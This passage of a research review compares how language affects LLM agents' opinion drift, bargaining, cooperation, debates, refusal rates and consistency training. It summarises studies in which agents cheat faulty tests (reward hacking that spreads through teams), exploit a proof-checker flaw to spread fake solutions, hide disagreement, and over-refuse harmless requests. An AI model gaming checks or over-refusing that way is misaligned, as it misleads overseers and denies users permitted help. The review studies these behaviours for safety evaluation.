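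Japan's movement had little to do with contact. In the first case, 74 of the 100 agents used English, but they did not share an opinion. The Indian agents thought trade tended to raise wages and the American agents did not, so the Japanese agents had no single English-language position to approach. The Indian and American agents read each other's posts in fairly balanced numbers for many rounds and still disagreed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using several languages helped keep the countries' opinions apart, but that cannot explain a difference between two groups that both used English.

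In the Zimbabwe case, the researchers chose the Dutch agents' opinion in advance. Five Zimbabwean news agents with the same instructions might have had the same effect, so the result does not show that Dutch is more persuasive than English, or that agents working in English change their opinions easily.

Translation also removed one of the main ways English might have an effect. A Japanese agent read an American post in Japanese, so it encountered the post's arguments but not its English wording. This resembles the translated-peer group described earlier, but without a matching group that reads the originals. Some English probably remained, because the paper's examples show a Japanese agent that reasons and posts in Japanese but receives its instructions in English. If every agent received English instructions, the single-language control groups contained some English too.

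Language may instead have influenced which posts the agents saw. The recommender compares posts using a multilingual model that turns text into numbers, and such models can rate two texts in the same language as more alike than their content justifies. The pattern of contact partly fits this explanation. Balanced exchange was most common between India and the United States, which shared a language. It was moderately common for a time between Brazil and Peru, whose languages are closely related, and much rarer between Japan and either of its partners. But agents from countries with the same or related languages may also have written about similar things, and South Korean agents read many foreign posts in the first rounds, which fits the explanation less well. Translating every post into one language before the recommender compares them would show whether language was responsible.

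The three cases therefore show selective convergence. Some agents approached others, some stayed where they were, and some appeared to converge without moving toward each other. Whether English has any special influence remains unknown, because each country's personas used only one language. A clearer test would run the same Indian personas in both Hindi and English, and the same Japanese personas in both Japanese and English.

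### Same people, different language

In one part of the study, Zhang and colleagues changed the language but kept the personas the same. They simulated 21 countries where English was not the assigned language, once with agents using the local language and once with agents using English. Agents had no contact with agents in other countries. The researchers then compared the agents' answers to the trade question with real survey answers.

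The local language gave a closer match than English in 13 of the 21 countries. If the two were equally likely to do better in each country, local languages would do at least this well by chance about 19% of the time. The size of the differences is somewhat stronger evidence that the local language helps. It reduced the error by up to 0.18, on a scale where the largest possible error is 0.82, with the largest gains in languages such as Ukrainian, Thai, Arabic and Bengali. English's advantage was at most 0.11, and nearly all the countries where it did better are Spanish-speaking.

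These results come from one question, and the agents for 17 of the 21 countries ran on an older model, GPT-4o-mini. In a related test, its error on this question was 0.455 for Argentina, so some of the comparisons may be between two poor matches. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found no such benefit when they added the local language to a prompt that already named the country. But their models answered questions alone, while these agents read one another's answers for 20 rounds, so the benefit could come from the discussion as well as from the first answers.

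In either case, the comparison suggests that the same personas can hold different opinions when they talk in different languages, but the two versions of each country never talked to each other.

Another test instead keeps the language the same and varies the agents' nationality, using agents from Argentina, Bolivia and Peru that all work in Spanish. The researchers chose Argentina for its largely European heritage and Bolivia for its largely Indigenous heritage, and predicted that a mixture of the two would resemble Peru. They ran 50 agents from each country separately, then let the Argentine and Bolivian agents talk to one another. To compare the groups, they represented the meaning of every post in numbers, much as Amayuelas and colleagues did, and calculated how far each group's average was from Peru's.

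| Question and model | Argentina to Peru | Bolivia to Peru | Argentina and Bolivia together to Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and wages, Llama-4-Maverick | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| Gap between rich and poor, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0275 | 0.0276 | 0.0183 |

The combined group was closest to Peru in both rows. But averaging two different groups can have this effect even if they never talk, because the midpoint between two positions can be closer to a third than either of them is. In the first row, pooling the posts from the separate runs would give a distance from Peru of about 0.050 if the Argentine and Bolivian averages were roughly 0.1 apart. The paper reports neither the distance between those averages nor the result of pooling the posts. The test shows that agents with different national personas write differently in the same language, but it is weak evidence that conversation produced a new,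 Peruvian-like position.

### Bargaining in one language at a time

The other experiments compared groups that each used a single language. They show what single-language control groups might look like, but they cannot show a pull from one language towards another. If two agents behave differently in Arabic than in English from the start, or change differently as they talk, an English-only group is a poor control for an agent working in Arabic.

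*The Language of Bargaining* reports 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. Each game paired two of four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 units, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

| Language | Average opening offer | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
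| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |

A player makes its opening offer before it has heard from its partner, so the lower offers in Punjabi reflect a difference in starting behaviour, not drift. Players may have accepted fewer proposals in Punjabi because of those offers. In Gujarati, the opening offers were almost the same as in English but players accepted fewer proposals, so the difference arose after the opening offer. This might not be drift either, because the second player could have been less willing to accept proposals from the start. The lower acceptance rate in Hindi was not statistically significant.

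The other two games do not suggest that the Indian languages made agents less cooperative in general. Buyers and sellers negotiating a price nearly always reached a deal in every language, and neither side gained significantly more in one language than in another. When agents exchanged resources, they traded more in the three Indian languages (18.6 to 18.8 units on average) than in English (16.1), but ended up with similar amounts.

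The instructions could explain some of these differences. Agents in the Indian-language games were told "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly", while agents in the English games were not given a language instruction. "Negotiate accordingly" might lead a model to imitate a supposedly Punjabi style of bargaining, for example. The main results held when the researchers reworded the instruction or wrote it in the language itself, but they do not report a test in which agents received the same instruction about English.

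A newer experiment shows more clearly that a difference can develop during a conversation. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, ran 432 negotiations between a buyer and a seller in English or Korean. Buyers made nearly the same opening offers in both languages, but as they talked, sellers conceded more in Korean, and final prices were lower. Deals were also 24.8 percentage points more common in Korean, but only when the buyer was told to be headstrong or was given no personality. Cooperative buyers nearly always reached a deal in either language.

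Korean-speaking agents, especially sellers, also softened their refusals and counter-offers with more polite language. Eom and Khandwekar think this politeness explains the concessions, but both could result from some other effect of Korean. Either way, two agents that take similar positions in a private test might move by different amounts depending on the language they talk in. The siblings' assistants, for example, might compromise more or less easily in Arabic than in English, even if they started equally far apart.

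### Cooperation with and without messages

Experiments on cooperation also find differences between languages, but no language consistently produces the most cooperation. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by a fixed factor before everyone receives an equal share. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes ten-round games with models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Cooperation in English generally started higher and fell gradually, while in Vietnamese it often fell steeply in the first few rounds and ended lower. The paper suggests, but did not test, that English prompts may evoke fairness more strongly.

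*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other, Llama was more cooperative in Vietnamese than in the other two languages. The lower cooperation in Vietnamese found with a different game and different models does not appear to hold here.

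The researchers also ran every game with and without messages. In the version with messages, each agent sent one message before every decision. Comparing the two versions helps in studying drift because it can separate the effect of talking from the effect of the prompt's language. They used a second game, the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players prefer different outcomes but both lose if they choose differently. Two assistants that must agree on a single recommendation are in a similar position.

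| Model and game | Effect of messages in English | In Arabic | In Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prisoner's dilemma | More cooperation in most settings | More cooperation | Less cooperation |
| GPT-4o, prisoner's dilemma | Slightly less cooperation | Slightly less cooperation | Slightly less cooperation |
| Llama, Battle of the Sexes | Often slightly worse coordination | Often slightly worse coordination | Equal or better coordination |

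Messages in Vietnamese had the opposite effect on Llama from messages in English, and both effects reversed from one game to the other. The reversal between games is less certain because the results for the Battle of the Sexes varied widely between runs. Even so, a researcher could not assume that talking affects agents the same way in every language and then attribute any remaining difference to a partner's language. The decisions reflect strategy as well as values, since an agent may betray its partner because it expects to be betrayed.

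Groups can also become less cooperative without any agent deciding to change its strategy. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas using strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Over 100 generations, strategies spread by replication and changed through mutation. Hindi networks drifted towards betrayal, French networks were the most volatile, and English networks kept a balanced mix of strategies. Each network apparently used only one language, since the study describes the networks by language.

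"Drift" has a different meaning here. If a ruthless strategy replaces a generous one, the population behaves differently because it has different members, not because a conversation has persuaded any agent. Something similar could happen on an open platform if users copied the settings of successful agents. A study of value drift would need to follow the same agents over time to distinguish replacement from persuasion.

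Instructions can also affect groups differently in different languages. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, studied ten-member groups that each used a single language, and gave a growing share of the agents instructions meant to make them behave well. As that share grew, a combined measure of harmful group behaviour fell sharply in English but rose in Japanese. The fall in English appeared in all three model families tested, while the rise in Japanese depended on the model. Identical instructions may therefore not keep two single-language control groups comparable.

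### Debates that return to earlier arguments

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) examined what agents said during debates. Four recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, debated 71 topics in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Each debate had eight turns, and all the agents had to write in the same language. For each topic, the models kept the same roles in every language, so differences between languages could not come from a different choice of speakers.

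Another model divided every turn into separate arguments. Lai then compared each argument with the earlier ones in the same debate:

repetition score for a turn = average, over its arguments, of the similarity to the closest earlier argument

Lai measured the similarity of the arguments by turning them into numbers with three different models. Chinese debates scored 0.047 to 0.053 higher than English ones, depending on the model, and scored higher for all four debaters and in repeated runs. Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish scored higher than English with two of the models and lower with the third, so Chinese was the only language with a consistent difference.

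Much of that difference may come from the way the similarity models process Chinese. When Lai translated a sample of Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009. Translation itself can change the score, so Lai also translated the English debates into another language and back. Compared with those, the gap was 0.014. Some of the difference therefore seems to come from the arguments themselves, but much less than the original gap of 0.047.

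The score also captures more than repetition, because an agent that rebuts a point has to return to it. Scores agreed only weakly with human judgements of whether individual pairs of arguments were repetitive, but they were more informative about the debates as a whole. In Chinese, 13.7% of arguments were among the most similar tenth, compared with 6.3% in English, and human reviewers found more real repetition in that tenth. Asking agents to introduce something new in every turn lowered the scores in all six languages but did not significantly narrow the gap between Chinese and English.

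The agents argued for assigned sides, and Lai did not ask for their own opinions before or after the debate, so the study did not measure drift. It does suggest how drift might differ between languages. If agents working in Chinese repeat arguments more often than agents working in English, the effect of repetition that Hu and Qu found might make them influence one another more. A researcher could test this by giving agents in both languages the same number of repeated arguments and comparing how far their private answers move.

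## Refusals and other safety behaviour across languages

The sister might ask her assistant which of her father's medicines are dangerous to take together, so that the carer doesn't give them together. The request is harmless, but a cautious model might refuse it because it touches on poisoning. If the model answers in Arabic but refuses in English, the language of the request may determine whether the warning reaches the siblings' joint advice.

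A value survey would not detect this difference, because it records which considerations a model ranks higher. A safety evaluation scores what a model refuses, permits or does. It needs both harmful requests, to measure how often the model wrongly helps, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, to measure how often it wrongly refuses, which is called over-refusal.

A model that refused everything would have a perfect score on harmful requests, so comparisons between languages also need the refusal rate on harmless ones. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in Arabic, but 90% and 15% in English, it is more cautious in English but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, points out that a model may appear to refuse and still give harmful information.

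Over-refusal can vary greatly between languages and models. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused around 22–33% in most of the South Asian languages tested, and Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest. A test using only harmful prompts could have made the Mistral model look unusually safe in Punjabi. Sonnet 4.6's Hindi refusals, described earlier, suggest that newer models can also over-refuse.

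*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that language changed the refusal rates of four models by very different amounts. Only 50 harmless requests passed its checks, too few to establish whether the models handled harmful requests differently or had become more likely to refuse any request.

### The official joint tests

Government AI safety institutes have run three joint testing exercises through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates them to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and finds no later published exercise.

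*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations from about 700 English prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, and some were harmless requests.

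A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning relevant and not enabling harm. Human annotators then checked these judgements and overruled the model where they disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The result for every language was within about 10–15% of the English result, which was usually slightly higher.

The differences were larger in individual categories than in the overall figures. English did worse than some other languages on privacy, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, acceptability in this category was only about 50% for at least one model. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single category, so the choice of backbone model could matter more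 than the language.

These results come from a single run in each language and two models that are now old. The acceptability rate also combines harmful prompts with harmless ones, and safety with relevance. A lower rate in one language may therefore mean that the model gave more harmful help or more irrelevant answers.

The July 2025 exercise is closer to the siblings' case because it tested agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and two other models judged their behaviour. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, so its scores are secondary. Human annotators could see the judge models' verdicts while making their own, which may have increased agreement between the annotators and the judges.

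### Newer models in system cards

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas. The tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic ran them on the model alone and on Claude.ai, where the model also receives standing instructions called a system prompt.

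| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests (alone / Claude.ai) | Harmless requests refused (alone / Claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% |

With the system prompt, all four models gave more safe responses but also refused more harmless requests. The prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of safe responses by nearly five points, twice the largest difference between the models when tested alone. A difference in instructions, like the one in the bargaining games described earlier, could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of language.

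The percentages in the table pool all seven languages, so a weakness in one language can go unnoticed. A model that responded safely to 97% of harmful requests in six languages and 80% in the seventh would average 94.6%, close to Fable 5.1's result. Nothing suggests that this happened, since Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported some results by language. Safety on harmful requests was similar across languages, though slightly lower in English than in the others. Caution towards harmless requests varied somewhat. If this pattern holds in conversations between agents, a pull towards English would not necessarily make a group safer.

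Those tests had become too easy to distinguish recent models, so Anthropic wrote harder ones, with 140,000 prompts instead of 6,000. On the harder harmless requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. These tests are the best able to reveal over-refusal, but Anthropic ran them only in English. OpenAI also scores both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both.

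### Why refusal rates differ between languages

A model may understand a language poorly, its safety training may work less well in that language, or the grader may misread its answers. These problems would affect a conversation between agents differently. Poor understanding could affect how an agent interprets everything its partner writes, while a grader's error would not affect the conversation.

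Weak understanding can make a model look safer than it is. Vij and colleagues found more nonsensical answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, which may be harmless only because they are useless. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports a similar effect in two small models given prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When the models did not refuse, their answers scored 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English, but 51 and 55 in other languages. The researchers think the models followed the prompts less competently in those languages. A length limit also cut off more of the non-English answers, which made them less specific and lowered their scores.

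Other evidence points to training. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in those with a moderate amount and 43.9% in those with little. Yet the models' hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests, with an accuracy above 0.85 in most languages (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

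The models therefore had information that the requests were harmful, but often did not refuse them. They probably understood the requests at least partly, although a model can represent a request as harmful without grasping its details. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) supports the training explanation. Models given safety training only in high-resource languages did consistently worse in other languages than models whose training included those languages.

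More safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers need to test such requests in every language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports over-refusal by language before and after multilingual safety training, including for 16 languages left out of that training.

Similar judge errors affected the multilingual joint exercise. Its judge model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Most often, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful content, and the judge accepted the answer. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi also tended to be indirect, which may make them harder for a judge to recognise.

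Using human verdicts keeps the judge's errors out of the exercise's main results, but the annotators did not all apply the same standard. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law and the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers.

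For the question about medicines, a researcher could ask the model in each language to explain the request and say whether it is harmful. If the model explained the request correctly and called it harmless but still refused in one language, poor understanding would be an unlikely cause. Native speakers could then confirm that the answer was a refusal. Any remaining difference between languages would suggest that training was the cause.

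### Three ways a mixed group could behave

Even accurate refusal rates for each agent do not predict what a group will do. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Mixing languages may add another difficulty, because agents in a mixed-language group read prompts that mix languages. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) that safety training can weaken on such prompts.

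A group could follow its most permissive member, its most cautious member or the majority. The siblings' two assistants cannot form a majority if they disagree, so a test needs at least three agents. Suppose that, on a chosen set of requests, cautious agents refuse 90% of the time and permissive agents 20%. If they decide independently, each rule predicts a different refusal rate for the group:

| Members | Most permissive decides | Most cautious decides | Majority decides |
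|---|---|---|---|
| Two cautious, one permissive | 16% | 99% | 85% |
| One cautious, two permissive | 4% | 94% | 33% |

When the most permissive member decides, the group refuses only if all three agents refuse, so the first figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 16%. Researchers should run both kinds of group, because following the majority and following the most cautious member give similar results in the first row and are much easier to tell apart in the second.

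As with the peer scores described earlier, a group's procedure can produce any of these results without any agent drifting. If any assistant can send its answer straight to the siblings, the most permissive one effectively decides, whereas the most cautious one does if all of them must approve the answer. Private tests before and after the discussion would show whether any agent had also drifted.

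Researchers also need to separate the effect of an agent's caution from the effect of its language. They could use one set of requests that the model usually refuses in English but answers in Arabic, and another that it usually answers in English but refuses in Arabic. A group that follows its most permissive member will side with the Arabic-language agents on the first set and the English-language agents on the second, while a group that favours English will side with the English-language agents on both. Each set should include harmful and harmless requests, and researchers should vary which language is in the majority.

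A group may also fail to settle on any shared behaviour. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers, boycotted the task and filed complaints. A group average would have hidden this split.

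### How cheating spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how one agent's misbehaviour affects others. Its 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it worked, and about 80% of them ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

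Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheat was not the only cause. The team instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence and no cheat to copy, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, so it measures their effect more cleanly:

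| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating might therefore not spread in a mixed-language group running on Claude, whichever languages its agents used.

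Rejecting the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, since they copied the same code far more often when the record labelled it accepted. The cheat also showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which no other code passed.

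In these results, neither the majority nor the most permissive member always prevailed. In one experiment, a single cheater among six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, even though the record did not label any code as accepted. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. A single warning was less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted: 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record had not labelled the cheat.

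Cheating could also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed every agent the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying does not explain every case, since some agents cheated before any neighbour had. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

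The effect lasted mainly while the earlier conversation remained in the prompt. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

None of the 17 experiments varied the language that agents used, and the instructions quoted in the paper are in English. The experiments therefore didn't test whether cheating spreads between agents working in different languages. An Arabic-language agent could probably copy an English-language agent's cheat without a translation, because programming code looks much the same whatever language the instructions are in. The acceptance label and the warnings are in ordinary language, so they might have more or less effect in Arabic.

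A direct test would keep the code identical and vary the language of the label and the warning independently between Arabic and English, with agents working in each language. Comments and variable names in the code would need to be neutral, or they could reveal the cheater's language. If an English warning prevented less cheating among Arabic-language agents than the same warning in Arabic, a mixed group could be less safe than either single-language group. The experiment would also need a backbone model that cheats only some of the time, because a model that always reports the fault, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, would leave no difference to measure.

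## Deciding whether convergence is a fault and what to do about it

Whether the convergence between the siblings' assistants is a problem depends on what they now agree about and what made them agree. The controls described so far can show only that the assistants moved closer together and that one moved more than the other.

### Consistency and variation

The brother reads only the Arabic advice, so he cannot know whether the same model would have warned him about something in English. He needs any warning about his father's medicines that an English reader would get. This is the case for giving the same substance and protection in both languages.

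The best objection is that consistency requires a standard, and developers will often choose English because models tend to perform best in it. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making answers agree across languages, but cautions that enforcing agreement too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures.

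Variation can be argued for because speakers of different languages may want different manners and priorities. Directness that seems helpful in one language can seem rude in another. Anthropic considers this a possible reason for Claude's differences between languages. The company's constitution for Claude includes warmth, caution and honesty among the values Claude should express, but does not specify how they should vary by language.

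However, nobody chose the variation that exists now. Anthropic does not know which differences its users want, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing the language brought models' answers little or no closer to those of people who speak it. An Arabic speaker who prefers blunt advice gains nothing from a model that is gentler in Arabic. A user's stated preferences are a better reason to adapt than the language they write in.

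Each argument is stronger for some parts of an answer than for others.

| Part of the answer | In the siblings' case | Should it vary with language? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which medicines are dangerous together | No, although some facts, such as the law on care, depend on the country |
| Safety limits | Whether to help someone lock the father in | No |
| Tone | How gently to point out a problem with the brother's plan | Yes, if he still understands the problem |
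| Contested moral judgements | Whether family duty outweighs the father's wishes | Not by default, but it can follow priorities the user has stated |

### A business plan and a family dispute

Anthropic's example of giving feedback in Hindi and in Russian on a business plan illustrates these distinctions. Suppose the plan is for a café that will run out of cash in its fifth month. The Hindi reply begins by praising the idea, and the Russian one begins with the cash shortage. The replies differ only in tone if both explain the shortage and advise the owner not to sign a lease yet. But if the Hindi reply leaves the shortage out, the difference is one of substance, and the Hindi speaker could lose money.

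Anthropic's results do not show which is more likely, because the Warmth–Rigor axis mixes tone with substance. Humour and polite language are mostly tone, but correcting details and asking for evidence affect what the user learns. A researcher could list the plan's flaws in advance, count how many each reply mentions, and then ask Hindi and Russian readers whether they would invest. Asking readers is necessary because a reply can mention a flaw so gently that people miss it.

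A dispute about family authority is harder. Suppose the brother believes he should decide where their father lives because he is the eldest son, and the sister believes their father should decide. The father's diagnosis and the cost of a carer are facts, and the assistant's tone can differ between languages, but no fact determines who should have the final say. An assistant that gave the same verdict in both languages would have to take one side, while one that supported the brother in Arabic and the sister in English would be basing its verdict on the language used.

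Both drafts could instead cover the same considerations, including the father's wishes, and explain that the family decides how to rank them. People would still disagree about some cases. If the father understands his situation and refuses to move, some would treat his refusal as a limit on what the family can decide, while others would let family authority outweigh it. Whoever runs the assistants has to set such limits, preferably before seeing any results. Otherwise they could call any convergence they dislike a safety failure.

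### What caused the agreement

Agreement is legitimate when new information or a good argument caused it, for example if the Arabic-language assistant changes its advice because it learns that the father has twice refused to move. Agreement caused by the size of the majority, repetition or the language of the messages is suspect, because none of these is a reason to prefer one arrangement for the father.

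A majority can be good evidence if its members have independent information. But agents that share a backbone model and read the same messages may only be repeating one another, so Hu and Qu warn against treating their agreement as independent evidence. The risk of a misleading majority may be greater for difficult questions, since Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority more often on harder tasks.

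An agent's explanation of why it changed is unreliable. When the models in Hu and Qu's experiment abandoned a correct answer, they gave the wrong one an average probability of 92%, and their explanations rarely mentioned the text that had influenced them.

Comparing experimental conditions works better. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o reconsidered its exam answers under three conditions: alone, after seeing other agents' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. It changed its answer 2,436 times after seeing only the other agents' answers, and in 55% of those cases it also changed its answer when reconsidering alone. Adding the reasoning raised the rate of change by only about four percentage points. Most of these changes therefore did not depend on a peer's argument, although an argument might matter more in a family dispute than in an exam.

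Agents can also agree because they have stopped mentioning the facts that divided them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts and opposing positions on everyday dilemmas and news issues. After three rounds, the messages of groups running on GPT-4.1 contained only 27% to 47% of the facts important to the issue, depending on the type of issue and which agents could read each other's messages. For Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, the range was 62% to 78%. The score counts only facts in the latest messages, so everyone may have already accepted some of the missing ones, but a group's final advice could still easily omit them.

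### Training a model to be consistent

When a model's facts or safety limits differ between languages before any conversation, the remedy is to change the model. Liu and colleagues do this with post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Their method uses the same questions and answer options in two languages. It first records how probable the original model considers each option in each language, then trains the model towards these targets:

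new English probability ∝ original English probability × (original Arabic probability)^b₁

new Arabic probability ∝ original Arabic probability × (original English probability)^b₂

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. b₁ and b₂ control how far each language moves, and the method sets them so that b₁ × b₂ = 1.

Suppose a model chooses "the father decides" over "the family decides" with a probability of 80% in English and 30% in Arabic. If b₁ and b₂ are both 1, the target is 63% in both languages. The target favors the English answer because the model was more confident in it, so equal settings do not guarantee equal influence. If b₁ is 0.1 and b₂ is 10, the English probability falls only to 79%, but the Arabic one rises to almost 100%. On a contested question, that setting would impose the English answer on Arabic speakers.

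The researchers tested the method on questions about general knowledge, facts and common sense, with nine models and 26 languages. When they trained five models on 12 languages at once, consistency rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale that compares how a model ranks the answers in each language. They then tested control over direction with English and Swahili:

| Setting | Consistency (49.4 before) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
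|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Hold Swahili steady | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Hold English steady | 56.6 | Stable or slightly higher | +4.2 points |

Holding one language steady only partly controlled which language's answers changed. When English was held steady, 19% of English answers and 54% of Swahili answers changed. When Swahili was held steady, 34% of English answers changed, but 45% of Swahili answers still did too.

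Liu and colleagues recommend holding the better-performing language steady, or using equal settings if the two perform similarly or policy requires balance. Accuracy cannot guide this choice for a contested moral judgement because there is no correct answer to score. Training one model only on high-school economics also increased its consistency in other subjects, such as anatomy and mathematics, by about 11 points. So a developer who wants consistent facts should check whether the training has also changed the model's answers about family duty.

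### Protecting disagreement within a group

Consistency training would not help if the conversation caused the problem. It might even hide it, by removing the difference between the assistants before they talk. Other remedies address causes within the group:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Agents hide their disagreement | Collect private votes before discussion and ask for honest answers |
| One side is larger or repeats itself | Show each argument once and report minority positions |
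| An agent starts reasoning in its partner's language | Fix the reasoning language |

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, provide the best evidence on hidden disagreement. They gave agents different clues to problems with a correct answer, then compared each agent's public statements with its private answers. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can win over the group only if agents hide their disagreement less often than a critical rate:

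critical rate = correction ÷ (correction + adoption)

The correction rate is how much more often open disagreement leads agents to the right answer than away from it. The adoption rate is how often an agent that publicly goes along with the majority also gives the majority's answer in private. If the correction rate is 0.6 and the adoption rate is 0.5, the critical rate is about 55%.

Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide disagreement less and increased the benefit of discussion, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to state their own answers improved results only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other models' public and private answers already matched. Honesty instructions are worth trying when private votes show hidden disagreement, but they will do little when an agent has also adopted the majority's view in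 private.

In Mansuri's study, models that reasoned before answering were more likely to adopt the majority's view, and discussion helped more with reasoning switched off. Soffer and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made models more resistant to a wrong majority. The tasks may explain the difference, since Mansuri's agents needed one another's clues while Soffer's could answer alone. The critical rate does not apply to a family dispute, because it has no correct answer, but a researcher can still measure how often the siblings' assistants hide or abandon their first positions.

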